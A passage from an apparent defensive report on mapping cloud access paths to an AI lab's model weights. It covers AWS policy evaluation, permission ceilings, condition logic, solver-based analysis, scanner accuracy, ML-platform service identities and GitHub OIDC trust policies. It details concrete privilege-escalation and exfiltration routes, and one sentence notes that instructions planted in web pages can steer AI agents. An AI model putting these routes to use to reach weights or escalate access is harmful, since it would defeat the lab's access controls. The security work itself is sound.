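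Even read-only permissions need checking. AWS's ready-made *ReadOnlyAccess* policy covers services across AWS and had reached version 185 by May 2026. An engineer should check whether the current version allows reading stored files as well as settings, because if it does, the collector would become the fifteenth principal that can read the lab's bucket. SpecterOps's GitHub collector requests only read permissions, except for one optional permission that GitHub doesn't offer in a read-only version. A lab that doesn't need the extra data can leave that permission out.

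The finished graph shows routes to the weights, so an intruder who steals it doesn't have to collect the data. Intruders already run AzureHound on machines they have broken into, but collection takes time and creates requests that defenders may notice. The lab should therefore restrict access to the graph and the raw collection files as tightly as access to the storage administrators' accounts, and delete files it no longer needs. The scheduled job that uploads new data needs only BloodHound's upload permission, so it shouldn't run as an administrator.

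AWSHound and BloodHound's free edition can run entirely on the lab's own machines. With the paid edition, SpecterOps stores the graph in AWS data centers, according to its *BloodHound Enterprise Security Overview*. The paid edition adds support and continuous monitoring, but someone who broke into SpecterOps' systems might learn the routes to the weights without entering the lab's.

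## Denials, ceilings and conditions: deciding whether a permission is real

Before a collector draws an edge from the evaluation role to the checkpoint bucket, it has to check whether AWS would allow the access. According to SpecterOps, that depends on the principal, the action, the resource and the request context, which includes the network the request comes from, the time, and whether the user logged in with a second factor. The policies that determine the answer usually belong to different teams. If the collector gets the answer wrong, the graph will include a path that nobody can use or omit one that an attacker can use.

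### The AWS rule as a formula

AWS refuses every request by default, except those from an account's root user, the identity that owns the account. Any other principal needs a grant, which can come from an identity policy attached to the principal or a resource policy attached to a bucket, key or other resource. Other policies set ceilings on permissions but grant none. A permission boundary limits one principal, an organization policy sets limits above the level of single accounts, and someone assuming a role can add a session policy as a further limit. Any of these policies can contain an explicit denial, which overrides every grant.

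For a principal and a resource in the same account, the rule in the documentation from AWS (2025) amounts to:

allowed = ¬denied ∧ organization ∧ [direct ∨ ((identity ∨ role) ∧ boundary ∧ session)]

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". Each word in the formula is true or false for a given request:

- *denied*: at least one policy explicitly denies the request
- *organization*: the organization policies allow it
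- *direct*: the resource policy grants it to a particular user or login session
- *role*: the resource policy grants it to a role
- *identity*: an identity policy grants it
- *boundary* and *session*: that ceiling allows the request or doesn't exist

AWS has two kinds of organization policy. Service control policies limit what the principals in an account can do. A customer can set them for the whole organization, for units within it and for single accounts, and an action must be allowed at every level. Resource control policies limit access to the resources in an account. AWS includes one that allows everything and that customers can't remove, so the others restrict access only through explicit denials. Neither kind restricts the organization's management account, so that account is a poor place to keep a copy of the weights.

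The *direct* term is easy to overlook. If a bucket's policy grants read permission to a named user in the same account, that user's permission boundary doesn't limit the grant. A role's boundary also doesn't limit a grant that the bucket's policy makes to everyone and then narrows to that role with a condition, but it does limit a grant made to the role by name. An engineer therefore still has to read the bucket's policy, even if every employee has a boundary. Explicit denials and organization policies apply in all these cases.

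A static graph can usually treat *session* as true, because an attacker who assumes a role can leave out the session policy. But an attacker who steals an existing session is still limited by that session's policy.

When the principal and the resource belong to different accounts, both sides have to agree:

allowed = ¬denied ∧ organization ∧ identity ∧ boundary ∧ session ∧ resource

Here *resource* means that the resource policy grants access to the principal or to the principal's whole account. A tool can't determine this by evaluating each policy separately and combining the results. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using a role in one account that asks to read a bucket in another. The bucket's policy names only the role's account. AWS allows the request if the role's own policy does, because an account can pass its access on to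 its roles. A tool that looks only for the role in the bucket's policy finds no match and wrongly reports that AWS will refuse. The tool has to check the bucket's policy twice, once for the role and once for the account.

### Storage, roles and keys

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes permissions within one account as the union of what identity and resource policies grant. Storage works this way, but the policy on a role or key must always allow access in some form.

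| Action | Same account | Different accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Read a stored file | The identity policy or the bucket policy | Both |
| Assume a role | The trust policy, plus an identity policy unless the trust policy names the user or role | Both |
| Decrypt with a key | The key policy alone, an identity policy if the key policy delegates to the account, or a grant | The key policy and an identity policy |

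Keys need the most care because a principal can get permission to decrypt by three routes. A key policy that names a principal is enough to let that principal decrypt. If the key policy instead delegates to the account as a whole, every identity policy in the account that permits decryption takes effect. A broad administrator policy then includes the right to decrypt checkpoints, even if whoever wrote it never thought about model weights. Without that delegation, the same administrator policy gives no access to the key. The third route is a grant, a separate record that authorizes particular operations with a key. A reviewer who reads only policies won't see it.

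The example lab should record whether each of its nine decrypting principals gets its permission through the key policy, an identity policy or a grant, because that determines which policy the lab would have to edit, or whether it would have to withdraw a grant, to remove the permission.

### A deployment role whose escalation disappears

SpecterOps gives an example of a permission that a policy grants but that has no effect. The identity policy of ci-deploy-role, a role that deploys software, grants permission to create functions, change the code of existing functions, and pass a role to a service, which means choosing the role that a new function runs under. The first and third permissions would let the role create a function that runs under an administrator role and then act as that administrator.

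The role also has a permission boundary, and only permissions in both documents take effect:

| Permission | Identity policy | Boundary | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create functions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change function code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass a role to a service | Yes | No | No |
| Create and write logs | No | Yes | No |

The boundary blocks the escalation, but a reviewer could miss this because it contains no denial and never mentions passing roles. AWSHound omits the false edge that a tool reading only identity policies would draw here.

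However, the boundary closes only the route through a new function. ci-deploy-role can still change the code of existing functions. If one of them already runs under an administrator role, ci-deploy-role can take it over, just as the example lab's data engineer can take over the reporting function.

Ceilings and denials also create edges. Adding the missing permission to the boundary would restore the escalation, so the graph should show who can edit the boundary. It should also show who can delete a policy that contains a denial.

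### Conditions that depend on the request

Policies can attach conditions to grants and denials, and a collector can resolve some of these conditions from the data it has. Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*, which compared four AWS scanners in 2021, includes a test role whose permission works only with a login token issued after the start of 2020, a condition every current token meets. Another role requires a token issued before that date, so its permission never works.

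Other conditions depend on a request that nobody has made yet. A policy might require the request to come from the office network, to follow a two-factor login, or to carry a certain tag. An offline evaluator can't resolve such a condition to true or false, so it needs a third value, "unknown".

Three-valued logic extends the ordinary rules by ranking false below unknown and unknown below true. "And" takes the lowest of its inputs, "or" takes the highest, and "not" swaps true and false but leaves unknown alone. If a principal can certainly read a file but its permission to decrypt is unknown, its access to the contents is unknown. If it certainly can't read the file, its access is false regardless of the key policy.

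Path search either follows an edge or doesn't, so the graph's builder has to decide how to treat unknown conditions. AWSHound keeps grants that it can't disprove and ignores denials that it can't confirm. In the formulas above, a grant can only help a request and a denial can only hurt it, so this choice never removes a usable edge because of an unknown condition. It does add extra edges, some of which work only in circumstances that may never arise, so SpecterOps calls the resulting paths hypothetical. The opposite choice, dropping uncertain grants and applying uncertain denials, leaves only edges that work whatever the conditions turn out to be, but it omits paths that an attacker could use.

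An engineer can build both versions of the graph. The engineer needs the larger one to argue that an account can't reach the weights, because a path missing from the smaller one may be uncertain rather than impossible. A path in the smaller graph is better evidence for persuading a team to give up a permission.

At the example lab, the key policy lets three more service roles decrypt if the request carries a particular tag. All three are among the eight principals that can read the bucket but not otherwise decrypt. The smaller graph therefore has six principals with direct access and the larger has nine, and the lab should report six to nine until it knows who can set the tag. If the software running under these roles chooses its own tags, an attacker who controls the software can add the right one, and the count is nine. If only the job scheduler can set the tag, the attacker also needs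 control of the scheduler.

The same question applies to other conditions. A rule that requires a second factor doesn't stop a thief who steals a session after the user has passed the check. A network rule doesn't stop an intruder who is already on a machine inside that network. In a demonstration organization that SpecterOps built, a role in the staging account requires a shared identifier from anyone who assumes it, but the previous role on the path can read that identifier from a parameter store. (Conditions on the roles that build pipelines assume have their own section.)

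AWS takes a similar approach in Access Analyzer, its tool for finding who has access to a resource. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the tool evaluates only certain conditions, mainly ones that outside users can't directly influence. In the rare cases where it can't determine whether a policy gives an outsider access, it reports the access anyway, because AWS would rather raise a false alarm than miss real access.

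### What a logical solver can settle

Three-valued logic evaluates each condition separately, which can produce false edges. Suppose one policy lets a role read checkpoints only from the training network, and another denies all reads from that network. Both conditions are unknown, so a collector that keeps the grant and ignores the denial draws an edge. No request could succeed, because the condition that activates the grant also activates the denial. A program has to test both policies against the same request to detect this.

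A logical solver can do that. It takes a formula and searches for values that make it true, or proves that there are none. Amazon's Zelkova uses solvers to analyze AWS policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain how it translates a policy into a formula whose variables are the principal, action, resource and conditions of a request:

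allowed = (grant<sub>1</sub> ∨ grant<sub>2</sub> ∨ …) ∧ ¬(denial<sub>1</sub> ∨ denial<sub>2</sub> ∨ …)

Zelkova can then compare two policies by checking whether any request satisfies one but not the other. In the paper's example, the first policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. The second lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The second policy allows every request the first allows, but it also allows others, such as a stranger reading the class roster, so it makes most of the folder public. A security team can write its own requirement as a policy and run the same comparison. The example lab could check the bucket's policy against one that allows only its fourteen readers.

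The method also catches mistakes that are hard to see in a policy's text. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue whose policy checks that the sender is a particular source, but only when the request includes a sender. A request without a sender passes, so anyone can write to the queue.

Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of a random sample of one million policy questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if it times out or encounters an unsupported construct.

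That version of Zelkova analyzed one policy at a time. Barnett and colleagues, who work at AWS, added a model of how AWS combines policies of different types. They generated about 1,500 tests, and their model matched AWS's authorization engine on all of them. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation, which missed two edge cases. One involved permission boundaries and denials that apply to everyone except a list of named principals. AWS has since changed the documentation. The engine's code is not public, so outside developers must rely largely on that documentation, and their evaluators may contain similar mistakes.

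A solver can establish whether any request would succeed under a given set of policies, but not whether an attacker could make that request, for example by getting onto the right network, or whether the collector supplied every relevant policy. The graph's builder also has to add the rule that someone who can edit a function can act as its role, because the solver won't infer this from the policies alone.

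People disagree about how much this precision is worth. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, a paper published by Amazon, argues that third-party tools that match patterns in policy text are prone to false alarms and misses. The abstract of a conference talk, *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this kind of problem. A lab with one bucket and one key can reasonably use a fast evaluator for the whole graph and check the last few edges before the weights more rigorously. Access Analyzer can help with those edges, since it already runs on Zelkova. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes how it condenses a complex policy into a short list of statements about who has access.

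### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud grants permissions through allow policies. Administrators can also set deny policies on an organization, folder or project, which override any grant but can exempt particular principals. A principal access boundary policy limits which resources a group of principals can reach, whereas an AWS permissions boundary can also limit their actions. The lab could use a principal access boundary policy to confine contractors' accounts to their own projects, even if someone later grants them wider access.

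Both types of restriction work only for permissions that Google has included in their scope. Before removing an edge from the graph because of either one, an engineer should check that its scope includes the permission to read stored files. A tool that reads only allow policies will draw edges that Google Cloud blocks.

Azure combines all the role assignments that apply to a principal. A deny assignment overrides them, but customers can't create one directly; Azure does so itself, for example to protect resources that belong to a managed application. Customers can add attribute conditions to role assignments, such as one that allows reading only files with a certain tag. A condition narrows only its own assignment, so it has no effect if a second assignment grants the same permission unconditionally. It also doesn't restrict anyone who uses the storage account's access keys, because these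 bypass role assignments. The graph therefore needs an edge from every principal that can retrieve those keys.

Conditional Access, by contrast, applies when a principal signs in to Entra ID. It can require a second factor, for example, or a company-managed device. It determines whether the principal gets a token, which is a temporary proof of login. Role assignments then determine which files the token can open. In the graph, Conditional Access therefore affects the edges through which an attacker takes over an account, but not the edges from the account to the files. An attacker who steals a token after login may never face the check. Conditional Access also doesn't cover managed identities, which Azure maintains for customers' software.

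### How often the tools are wrong

Bishop Fox's 2021 comparison shows how particular gaps in a tool lead to particular errors:

| What the tool fails to handle | Resulting error |
|---|---|
| Explicit denials or organization policies | False paths |
| Limits on which resources a grant covers | False paths |
| Permissions that come from several policies | Missed paths, and false ones if a second policy contains a denial |
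| Grants of everything except a list of actions | Missed paths |
| Chains of more than one step | Missed paths |
| Conditions | Both |

At that time, none of the four scanners handled conditions in its automatic search, and only Principal Mapper took service control policies into account.

Published detection rates vary widely, even for the same tool. Unit 42 tested three scanners on 31 known escalation techniques from Bishop Fox's test set. Principal Mapper detected 77%, Pacu 68% and Cloudsplaining 61%. In April 2026, haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) reported results for five scanners on 32 paths from that set and 25 others:

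| Tool | All 57 paths | Bishop Fox's 32 |
|---|---|---|
| cloud-audit | 53 | 28 |
| Prowler | 37 | 31 |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 | 20 |
| Principal Mapper | 19 | 14 |
| CloudFox | 4 | 1 |

The person who ran the comparison also wrote cloud-audit, and the 25 additional paths come from its catalog, so the right-hand column is fairer. Even in that column, Principal Mapper found only 44% of the paths, although Unit 42 had used the same version. Scoring may explain part of the gap, since the author matched the tools' output to path names automatically and acknowledges that this introduces noise.

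Some misses were deliberate. For instance, cloud-audit ignores a principal that can add permissions to a role but can't assume it, so counting this as a miss penalizes the tool for leaving out a path that may not work. Other misses are more serious for a defender. Four of the paths start from a principal that can delete or detach a policy restricting it. Cloud-audit found all four, Principal Mapper found two, and the other scanners found none. The comparison also cites research by the security company Datadog, in which every open-source tool evaluated missed the same 27 of 65 documented paths.

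The sources even disagree about the edge that matters most to the example lab. Bishop Fox recorded in 2021 that Principal Mapper detects when someone can change a function's code and so act as its role. In the 2026 comparison, Principal Mapper missed the same technique. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, list code execution among three categories of escalation that Principal Mapper doesn't cover at all. The lab should check whether a scanner finds the data engineer's path before relying on it.

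Hu and Khurshid also built a benchmark of 2,500 artificial AWS configurations, averaging 137 users, roles and other entities each. They report that their detector found every escalation the existing tools missed, and that every path it finds is real by construction. That guarantee depends on their model of AWS, which represents entities, permissions and the flows between them but has no explicit term for denials, ceilings or conditions.

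None of these tests gives a false-positive rate. Unit 42, haitmg.pl, and Hu and Khurshid all measured detection on cases meant to contain an escalation. Bishop Fox's test set includes some configurations with no usable path, but its comparison records only whether each tool handles a feature. None of the tests includes AWSHound.

The lab can estimate its own rate of false edges by picking edges at random and trying each action in a test account with the same policies. If 100 random edges are all real, the true error rate is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence. If 3% of edges were false and the errors were independent, about 14% of five-edge paths would contain at least one false edge. In practice the errors cluster, because a single organization policy that the collector failed to read can make thousands of edges false.

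## Service identities of training, evaluation and inference platforms

The data engineer can reach a checkpoint because the reporting function runs under an identity with more permissions than the person who edits it. Machine-learning platforms extend this arrangement to whole research teams. A researcher writes code, and the platform runs it on rented machines under a service identity, a principal used by software. The code reads and saves checkpoints with that identity's permissions, even if the researcher has no permissions on the checkpoint bucket.

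At the example lab, 40 researchers can run code under the training role. None of them holds both read and decrypt permission directly, but the training role does, so any of them could use a training job to copy a checkpoint. This adds 40 people to those who can reach the weights.

### Why running code gives control of an identity

A running job needs credentials to open files, and cloud platforms usually supply them through a local service that any program on the machine can query. Code that someone adds to a training job can therefore do everything the job's identity can do. In the graph, this is an edge to the identity from each person who can choose or change the code. Several permissions have this effect:

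| Permission | Why it gives control of the identity |
|---|---|
| Submit a job | The job runs the submitter's code |
| Open a notebook | The notebook runs whatever its user types, under the notebook's role |
| Change a container image | Later jobs that use the image run the changed code |
| Write a script or model file that a job loads | The job may run code in the file |
| Open a shell on a training machine | Commands can use the machine's credentials |

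Unit 42 explains that loading a file in pickle, a common Python format for saving models, can run code stored in the file before any check on its contents. If the example lab saves checkpoints in this format, a principal that can write to the bucket but not read it could plant code in a checkpoint. The next job to resume from that checkpoint would run the code under the training role, which can read and decrypt everything in the bucket. The graph therefore needs an edge from each such writer to the training role. A format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, removes this risk from the checkpoint file, but not from any scripts stored beside it.

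### From a researcher to the checkpoints on a managed platform

Amazon SageMaker is AWS's managed service for training and running models. Its jobs and notebooks run under execution roles. According to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, whoever starts a training job or creates a notebook passes a role to the service, and every execution role has the same trust policy, which names SageMaker. Apart from any denials and ceilings, a person can run code under a role when three conditions hold:

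can run code as the role = *create* ∧ *pass* ∧ *trust*

Here *create* means that the person can start a job, *pass* means that they can hand this role to SageMaker, and *trust* means that the role's trust policy names SageMaker.

According to AWS documentation, the standard policy for SageMaker users, AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, satisfies *create* and *pass* for every role in the account. Its direct storage access is limited to buckets and files with "sagemaker" or similar words in their names, and files tagged for SageMaker. A reviewer who looks only at storage permissions might therefore conclude that the policy doesn't reach the checkpoint bucket, although its holders can start a job under the training role. An account with 40 such users and ten execution roles would have 400 user-to-role edges, even if each user uses only one role.

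Most labs use a scheduler to queue researchers' jobs and share out the hardware, but it doesn't necessarily restrict what researchers can access. AWS's sample policy for queueing SageMaker jobs through its scheduler, AWS Batch, also lets users pass any role to SageMaker. The attack path then runs from the researcher through the queue to a job, then to the training role and the checkpoints.

A lab can instead give permission to pass roles only to the scheduler, which chooses each job's role by its own rules. This is safer, but AWS data no longer shows which researchers can use which roles, because the rules are in the scheduler's configuration. The engineer has to export those rules and add the edges from researchers to roles. The graph also needs an edge from the scheduler to every role it can pass, since anyone who administers the scheduler can run code under all of them.

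The engineer may have to add the SageMaker edges too. Kohler lists ten AWS services that SpecterOps' commercial collector covered at launch, and SageMaker is not among them.

### The same chain on Kubernetes

Each namespace in a Kubernetes cluster has its own service identities, called service accounts. Someone who can start containers in a namespace can normally run them under any service account there. An administrator can bind a service account to a cloud role, so that containers running under that account receive the role's credentials. If the role can read model checkpoints, the attack path runs from a researcher who can start containers to the service account, then to the cloud role, and then to the checkpoints.

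Access is therefore best checked by namespace. If a lab runs its training jobs and its chart-drawing jobs in one namespace, anyone who can start a chart-drawing container can also start one under the training service account. Anyone who can open a shell in a running training container gets the same access. Giving each project its own namespace closes both routes, provided that researchers have these permissions only in their own project's namespace.

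The machines in a cluster also have cloud identities, which containers can often use unless an administrator blocks access. Software that builds clusters may give these identities broad permissions. For example, Ray, an open-source framework for spreading machine-learning work across many machines, creates a role when it sets up machines on AWS. That role has full access to every S3 bucket in the account, according to *Shadow Roles*, a May 2025 report by the cloud security company Aqua Security. Ray's maintainers had not replied to Aqua when it published the report.

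### Default identities at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

A team that doesn't choose an identity for its jobs gets the platform's default. Between 2024 and 2026, security companies found defaults on all three large platforms that gave jobs far more access than they needed.

| | Amazon SageMaker | Google Vertex AI | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What user code ran as | An execution role created during setup | A service agent, which Google creates and manages | The compute instance's identity, or the person who created the instance |
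| What it could reach | Every S3 bucket in the account, to read and write | Every storage bucket in the project | Whatever that identity or person could, up to a whole subscription |
| What the provider changed | Narrowed the role for new setups | Fixed two flaws reported in 2024, then revised its documentation | Runs scheduled jobs from a saved copy of their code |
| What to check now | The policies on every existing role | Anything that still runs as a service agent | Whether instances sign in as their creators |

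These companies sell products that find such problems, but the providers mostly disputed whether the behavior was a flaw, not whether it occurred. Google called one case "working as intended", and Microsoft told the researchers much the same.

**Amazon.** The role in Aqua's report came from SageMaker's quick setup, which many small teams use. Loading a model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, was enough to run the model author's code under that role. The code ran even when the user had disabled remote code, because that setting controls only Hugging Face's own library. The researchers used the role's write access to alter scripts that another AWS service would later run under a different role.

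The example lab's encryption would have kept this role from downloading a checkpoint, because the storage permissions Aqua found don't cover decryption with the lab's key.

According to Aqua Security, AWS responded by limiting the role to buckets created during setup and emailing customers about their existing roles. However, the European cloud edition of AWS's *Use quick setup for Amazon SageMaker AI* still listed the full S3 policy for this role in June 2026. These accounts conflict, so an engineer should read the policies on the actual role. According to the same page, quick setup assigns one role to every user and every shared notebook space in a SageMaker domain, which is a group of users with common settings. AWS's *Understanding domain space permissions and execution roles* states that all users in a domain can open its shared spaces, so raising the permissions of a shared space's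 role raises them for everyone in the domain.

Narrower storage access also leaves open a path through other roles. When a customer creates an execution role in the AWS console, AWS automatically attaches AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. Notebook code running under this role can start a job under any other role that trusts SageMaker, so a researcher can move from the notebook role to the training role without permission to read the checkpoint bucket.

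Since June 2026, new notebook environments have come with a policy for customizing models, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio now sets up in seconds with model customization ready* (2026). That policy covers creating training jobs and deploying models. In the same month, AWS published an optional policy for job roles that grants the two permissions a thief needs: reading every bucket in the account and decrypting through S3 with any key in the account. If the example lab's key policy delegates to the account, attaching this policy to one more role could create a seventh principal with full access.

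In November 2024, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* described two routes to models on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running them. In one, anyone with permission to create a custom training job could act as the service agent that ran it. That agent could read, write and delete every storage bucket in the project. Customer-managed encryption keys don't restrict readers on Google Cloud, so this single permission was enough to reach any checkpoint in the project.

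The other route began with a deployed model that contained malicious code. The model's service identity could read the other models deployed from the same project, including adapters, the small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning produces. The copies it could read were in a separate project that Google manages for the customer, so an inventory of the customer's own buckets would not have included them. Google fixed both flaws.

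The service agent kept its broad access, however. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found it attached to Ray clusters on Vertex AI in January 2026. Anyone with the Vertex AI Viewer role, which sounds read-only, could open a shell with full control of the cluster's main machine, then read and write storage as the service agent. Google passed the report to its product team without promising a change. The service agent's role also lists permission to obtain credentials for other service accounts, but the limited scope of the credentials on the machine blocked this. A graph built from the role alone would therefore contain a false edge, showing a takeover that the researchers could not perform.

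**Microsoft.** Azure Machine Learning keeps the scripts that its jobs run in a storage account. Orca Security showed in July 2025 that someone with write access to that account, and no other permissions, could change a script and have the next scheduled job run it. The script's access depended on the compute instance, where single sign-on by default let code act as whoever had created the instance. In Orca's test, that person was an owner of the whole subscription, and the low-privileged test account became an owner too.

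Microsoft replied that it treats access to this storage as equivalent to access to the compute instance. It has since changed scheduled jobs to run from a saved copy of the code, so changing a stored script no longer affects them. It also told Orca that a future version would disable single sign-on by default. The edge from storage to compute should stay in the graph, because a changed script can still take effect when someone registers or updates a component. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes a similar route from storage permissions to notebooks.

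According to Microsoft, anyone with Azure's read-only Reader role on a workspace can view the credentials of its data stores. If those credentials give access to a storage account that holds checkpoints, the graph needs an edge from every Reader of the workspace to that account.

### AI agents as principals

An AI agent is a program in which a model decides what to do next and calls tools to do it. Agents need credentials, which may belong to the person who gives them a task, the person who built them, or an identity of their own. Kohler says agents rarely act as the person who invoked them, and that agents and other software identities outnumber human ones by orders of magnitude, though he gives no count.

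Someone who can replace an agent's code can use all the agent's permissions, so this is a traversable edge. Shparaga and Hasson showed this on Google's Agent Engine, where permission to update an agent gave access to its service agent, and through it to stored conversations and storage buckets. Someone who can only send the agent messages is limited to what its tools allow and what the model will do in response. The same limits apply to an outsider who plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Access policies don't determine whether such an attempt would work, so an engineer can treat the edge like an unknown condition and include it only in the larger graph.

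Google's default service identity for agents resembled its default for training jobs. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported in March 2026 that an agent deployed on Agent Engine ran as a service agent that could read every bucket in the project. Google then documented this more explicitly and recommended that customers supply their own service account. Doing so closes the attack path only if that account has fewer permissions than the default service agent.

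In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, each agent's identity belongs to a blueprint, a template for creating many agents. Kohler warns that control of a blueprint may bring control of every identity under it, so the graph should have an edge from the blueprint to each identity. If one agent among fifty can read checkpoints, the developers who manage the blueprint may be able to read them too. SpecterOps' preview extension also maps agents built in Copilot Studio and workflows in Power Automate, two Microsoft tools that require little code. Some of those agents are open to the public, so the path to them starts from a node representing anyone on the internet.

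On AWS, agents can run under ordinary roles, so the rules for functions and jobs also apply to them. The optional job policy of June 2026 also allows jobs to invoke any agent in the same account through AWS's agent service. An engineer who finds that policy on a role should check what the account's agents can reach.

At the example lab, a coding agent that works with a researcher's credentials can submit jobs under the training role. An attacker can tamper with what the agent reads as another way to reach that role, although the agent adds no one to the 40.

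### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to give each job or project its own identity and let each researcher pass only the ones they need. Someone then has to work out what each job requires, create the roles and delete them afterwards. A lab that runs its own scheduler can instead keep a single role and have the scheduler add a session policy for each job. If only the scheduler can assume the role, researchers can't omit the policy. AWS also offers a ready-made permissions boundary for SageMaker projects that denies access to resources without the project's tag. The boundary exempts some kinds of resource, including entries in the model registry, and it depends on controlling who can change tags.

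Separate identities achieve little if all of them can read the whole bucket. Each should have access only to files under one checkpoint prefix, a shared string at the start of their names that works much like a folder. If the lab divided its 40 researchers equally among ten projects, each with its own role and prefix, only four people could reach a particular project's checkpoints through a job, although all 40 could still reach some checkpoint. A graph with a single "weights" node would not show this improvement, so the engineer would have to add a node for each model. The restriction is inconvenient for researchers who compare models across projects or start from another team's checkpoint, because each exception needs a new grant. Most projects may need such exceptions for the lab's most valuable model.

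Removing the training role's read permission would protect the stored files, but this is an option only for jobs that never resume from a checkpoint. Researchers' code could still access the weights that their own jobs hold in memory.

A loading service keeps the weights away from user code. It runs on separate machines under its own identity, reads the checkpoint, runs the operations researchers request and returns only the results. Researchers can query the service but not control it, so the edge from researchers to the service is not traversable.

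This is the most expensive remedy. It suits evaluation well, because most tests need only the model's answers. Training and research on a model's internals are harder to support, since they change or inspect the weights directly, and the lab would have to build and maintain a safe version of every operation they use. The service also needs a limit on its output, such as the monthly quota RAND suggests. If it works, the 40 researchers drop out of the count, and the people to count are those who can change the service's code or the pipeline that deploys it.

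## Build pipelines that log in to the cloud without stored keys

The example lab updates its inference service through a build pipeline, a series of automatic jobs that test, package and release code. The pipeline runs on GitHub, and its last job assumes an AWS deploy role that can replace the program on the inference servers. The deploy role can't read the checkpoint bucket, but the new program runs under the inference role, which can read and decrypt checkpoints. Anyone who controls the pipeline can therefore get the weights.

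GitHub's machines are outside the lab's AWS accounts, so the pipeline has to prove its identity to AWS on every run. How it does this determines which people the graph must connect to the deploy role.

### From stored keys to signed tokens

Teams used to create an AWS access key and save it in the pipeline's settings. Such a key works for anyone who copies it until somebody revokes it. In 2021 GitHub introduced an alternative, which Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) describes. It is a form of workload identity federation, in which the cloud accepts a statement from the pipeline's platform about which job is running. It uses OpenID Connect, a common standard for such statements, and works as follows:

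1. The job asks GitHub for a token. The workflow, the file that defines the pipeline's jobs, must permit this.
2. GitHub returns a signed token that expires within minutes. Its claims, or statements about the job, include an issuer (who signed the token), an audience (whom it is for) and a subject (which job it describes).
3. The job sends the token to AWS and asks for a particular role.
4. AWS verifies the signature with keys that GitHub publishes, and compares the claims with the role's trust policy.
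5. If everything matches, AWS returns temporary credentials for the role.

AWS accepts the token when this formula is true:

accepted = signature ∧ unexpired ∧ issuer ∧ audience ∧ subject

By default, only the token's subject distinguishes the lab's pipeline from a stranger's. GitHub signs tokens for all its customers under the same issuer name, and jobs that log in to AWS normally use the same audience, so a stranger's job can get a valid token with both values.

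### What the subject identifies

According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the default subject contains the organization, the repository and one further detail, which depends on how the job started:

| Job | Detail in the subject |
|---|---|
| Names an environment, such as "production" | The environment |
| Starts from a pull request (a proposed change), without an environment | The words "pull_request" |
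| Runs on a branch (a separate line of changes), in other cases | The branch |
| Runs on a tag (a label for one version), in other cases | The tag |

When a job names an environment, the subject in its token omits the branch. A trust policy that accepts the "production" environment therefore accepts a job that names it, whatever branch the job runs from, unless the environment has its own branch rule. GitHub and AWS both recommend adding such a rule.

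A trust policy can require an exact subject or use a wildcard. Tafani-Dereeper (2024), in *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments*, gives a series of conditions, each wider than the last. Applied to the example lab, they have these effects:

| Subject condition | Jobs that can assume the role |
|---|---|
| The inference repository's main branch | Jobs on that branch |
| The inference repository, then a wildcard | Jobs on any branch, tag, environment or pull request there |
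| The lab's organization and a slash, then a wildcard | Jobs in any of the lab's repositories |
| The organization's name, then a wildcard without the slash | The same, plus jobs in any organization whose name begins the same way |
| A wildcard alone, or no condition | Jobs in any repository on GitHub |

The fourth condition is easy to write by accident. If the lab's organization were called "examplelab", a stranger could register "examplelab-tools" and run a job there that AWS would accept.

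Even an exact match on the subject can be too broad, because GitHub lets customers change what the subject contains. If the lab reduced the subject to the organization's name, all its repositories would send the same subject, and an exact condition would accept them all. An engineer has to read the GitHub setting together with the AWS policy.

### How many trust policies were open

In 2023, Datadog's researchers searched public workflow files and collected more than 500 role names from over 275 AWS accounts. They tried to assume each role with a token from an unrelated repository, which a sound trust policy would reject. Datadog Security Labs reported that "a number" of the roles accepted it, and Tafani-Dereeper, who worked on the research, later put the total at dozens. All the role names came from public files, so the results don't show how common the problem was among AWS customers generally.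 A separate analysis by the dating company Tinder, *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*, found the mistake to be common.

One of the open roles belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service and could read and change copies of its private code. The trust policy in the team's source files appeared to restrict both the audience and the subject, but the two restrictions were in separate blocks with the same name. Terraform, the tool that turned the files into AWS settings, kept only the second block, so AWS received a policy with no subject condition. The team fixed the error within 26 hours and found no sign of misuse in its logs. Wiz's *A security community success story of mitigating a misconfiguration* found the same error in a popular tutorial, from which many teams had probably copied it. A reviewer reading the source files could easily have approved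 this policy, so a graph should use the policies that AWS holds.

Other services that log in to AWS can have the same weakness. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* reviewed more than twenty vendors and found that the important condition varies by vendor. One vendor's audience value looks like a random secret but is the same for every customer.

### Current defaults

AWS now refuses to create a trust policy for GitHub if the subject condition is missing or is only a wildcard. Wiz dates this restriction to September 6, 2023, while a later note by Datadog dates it to June 2025. Tafani-Dereeper's slides from April 2024 already quote the resulting error message, which supports the earlier date.

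The check still allows broad conditions. According to AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)*, the repository and branch are optional, and the console fills in a wildcard for whichever the engineer leaves blank. If the repository is blank, the role accepts every repository in the organization. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* says that AWS doesn't check existing trust policies until someone edits them, so an old role may still be open to all of GitHub.

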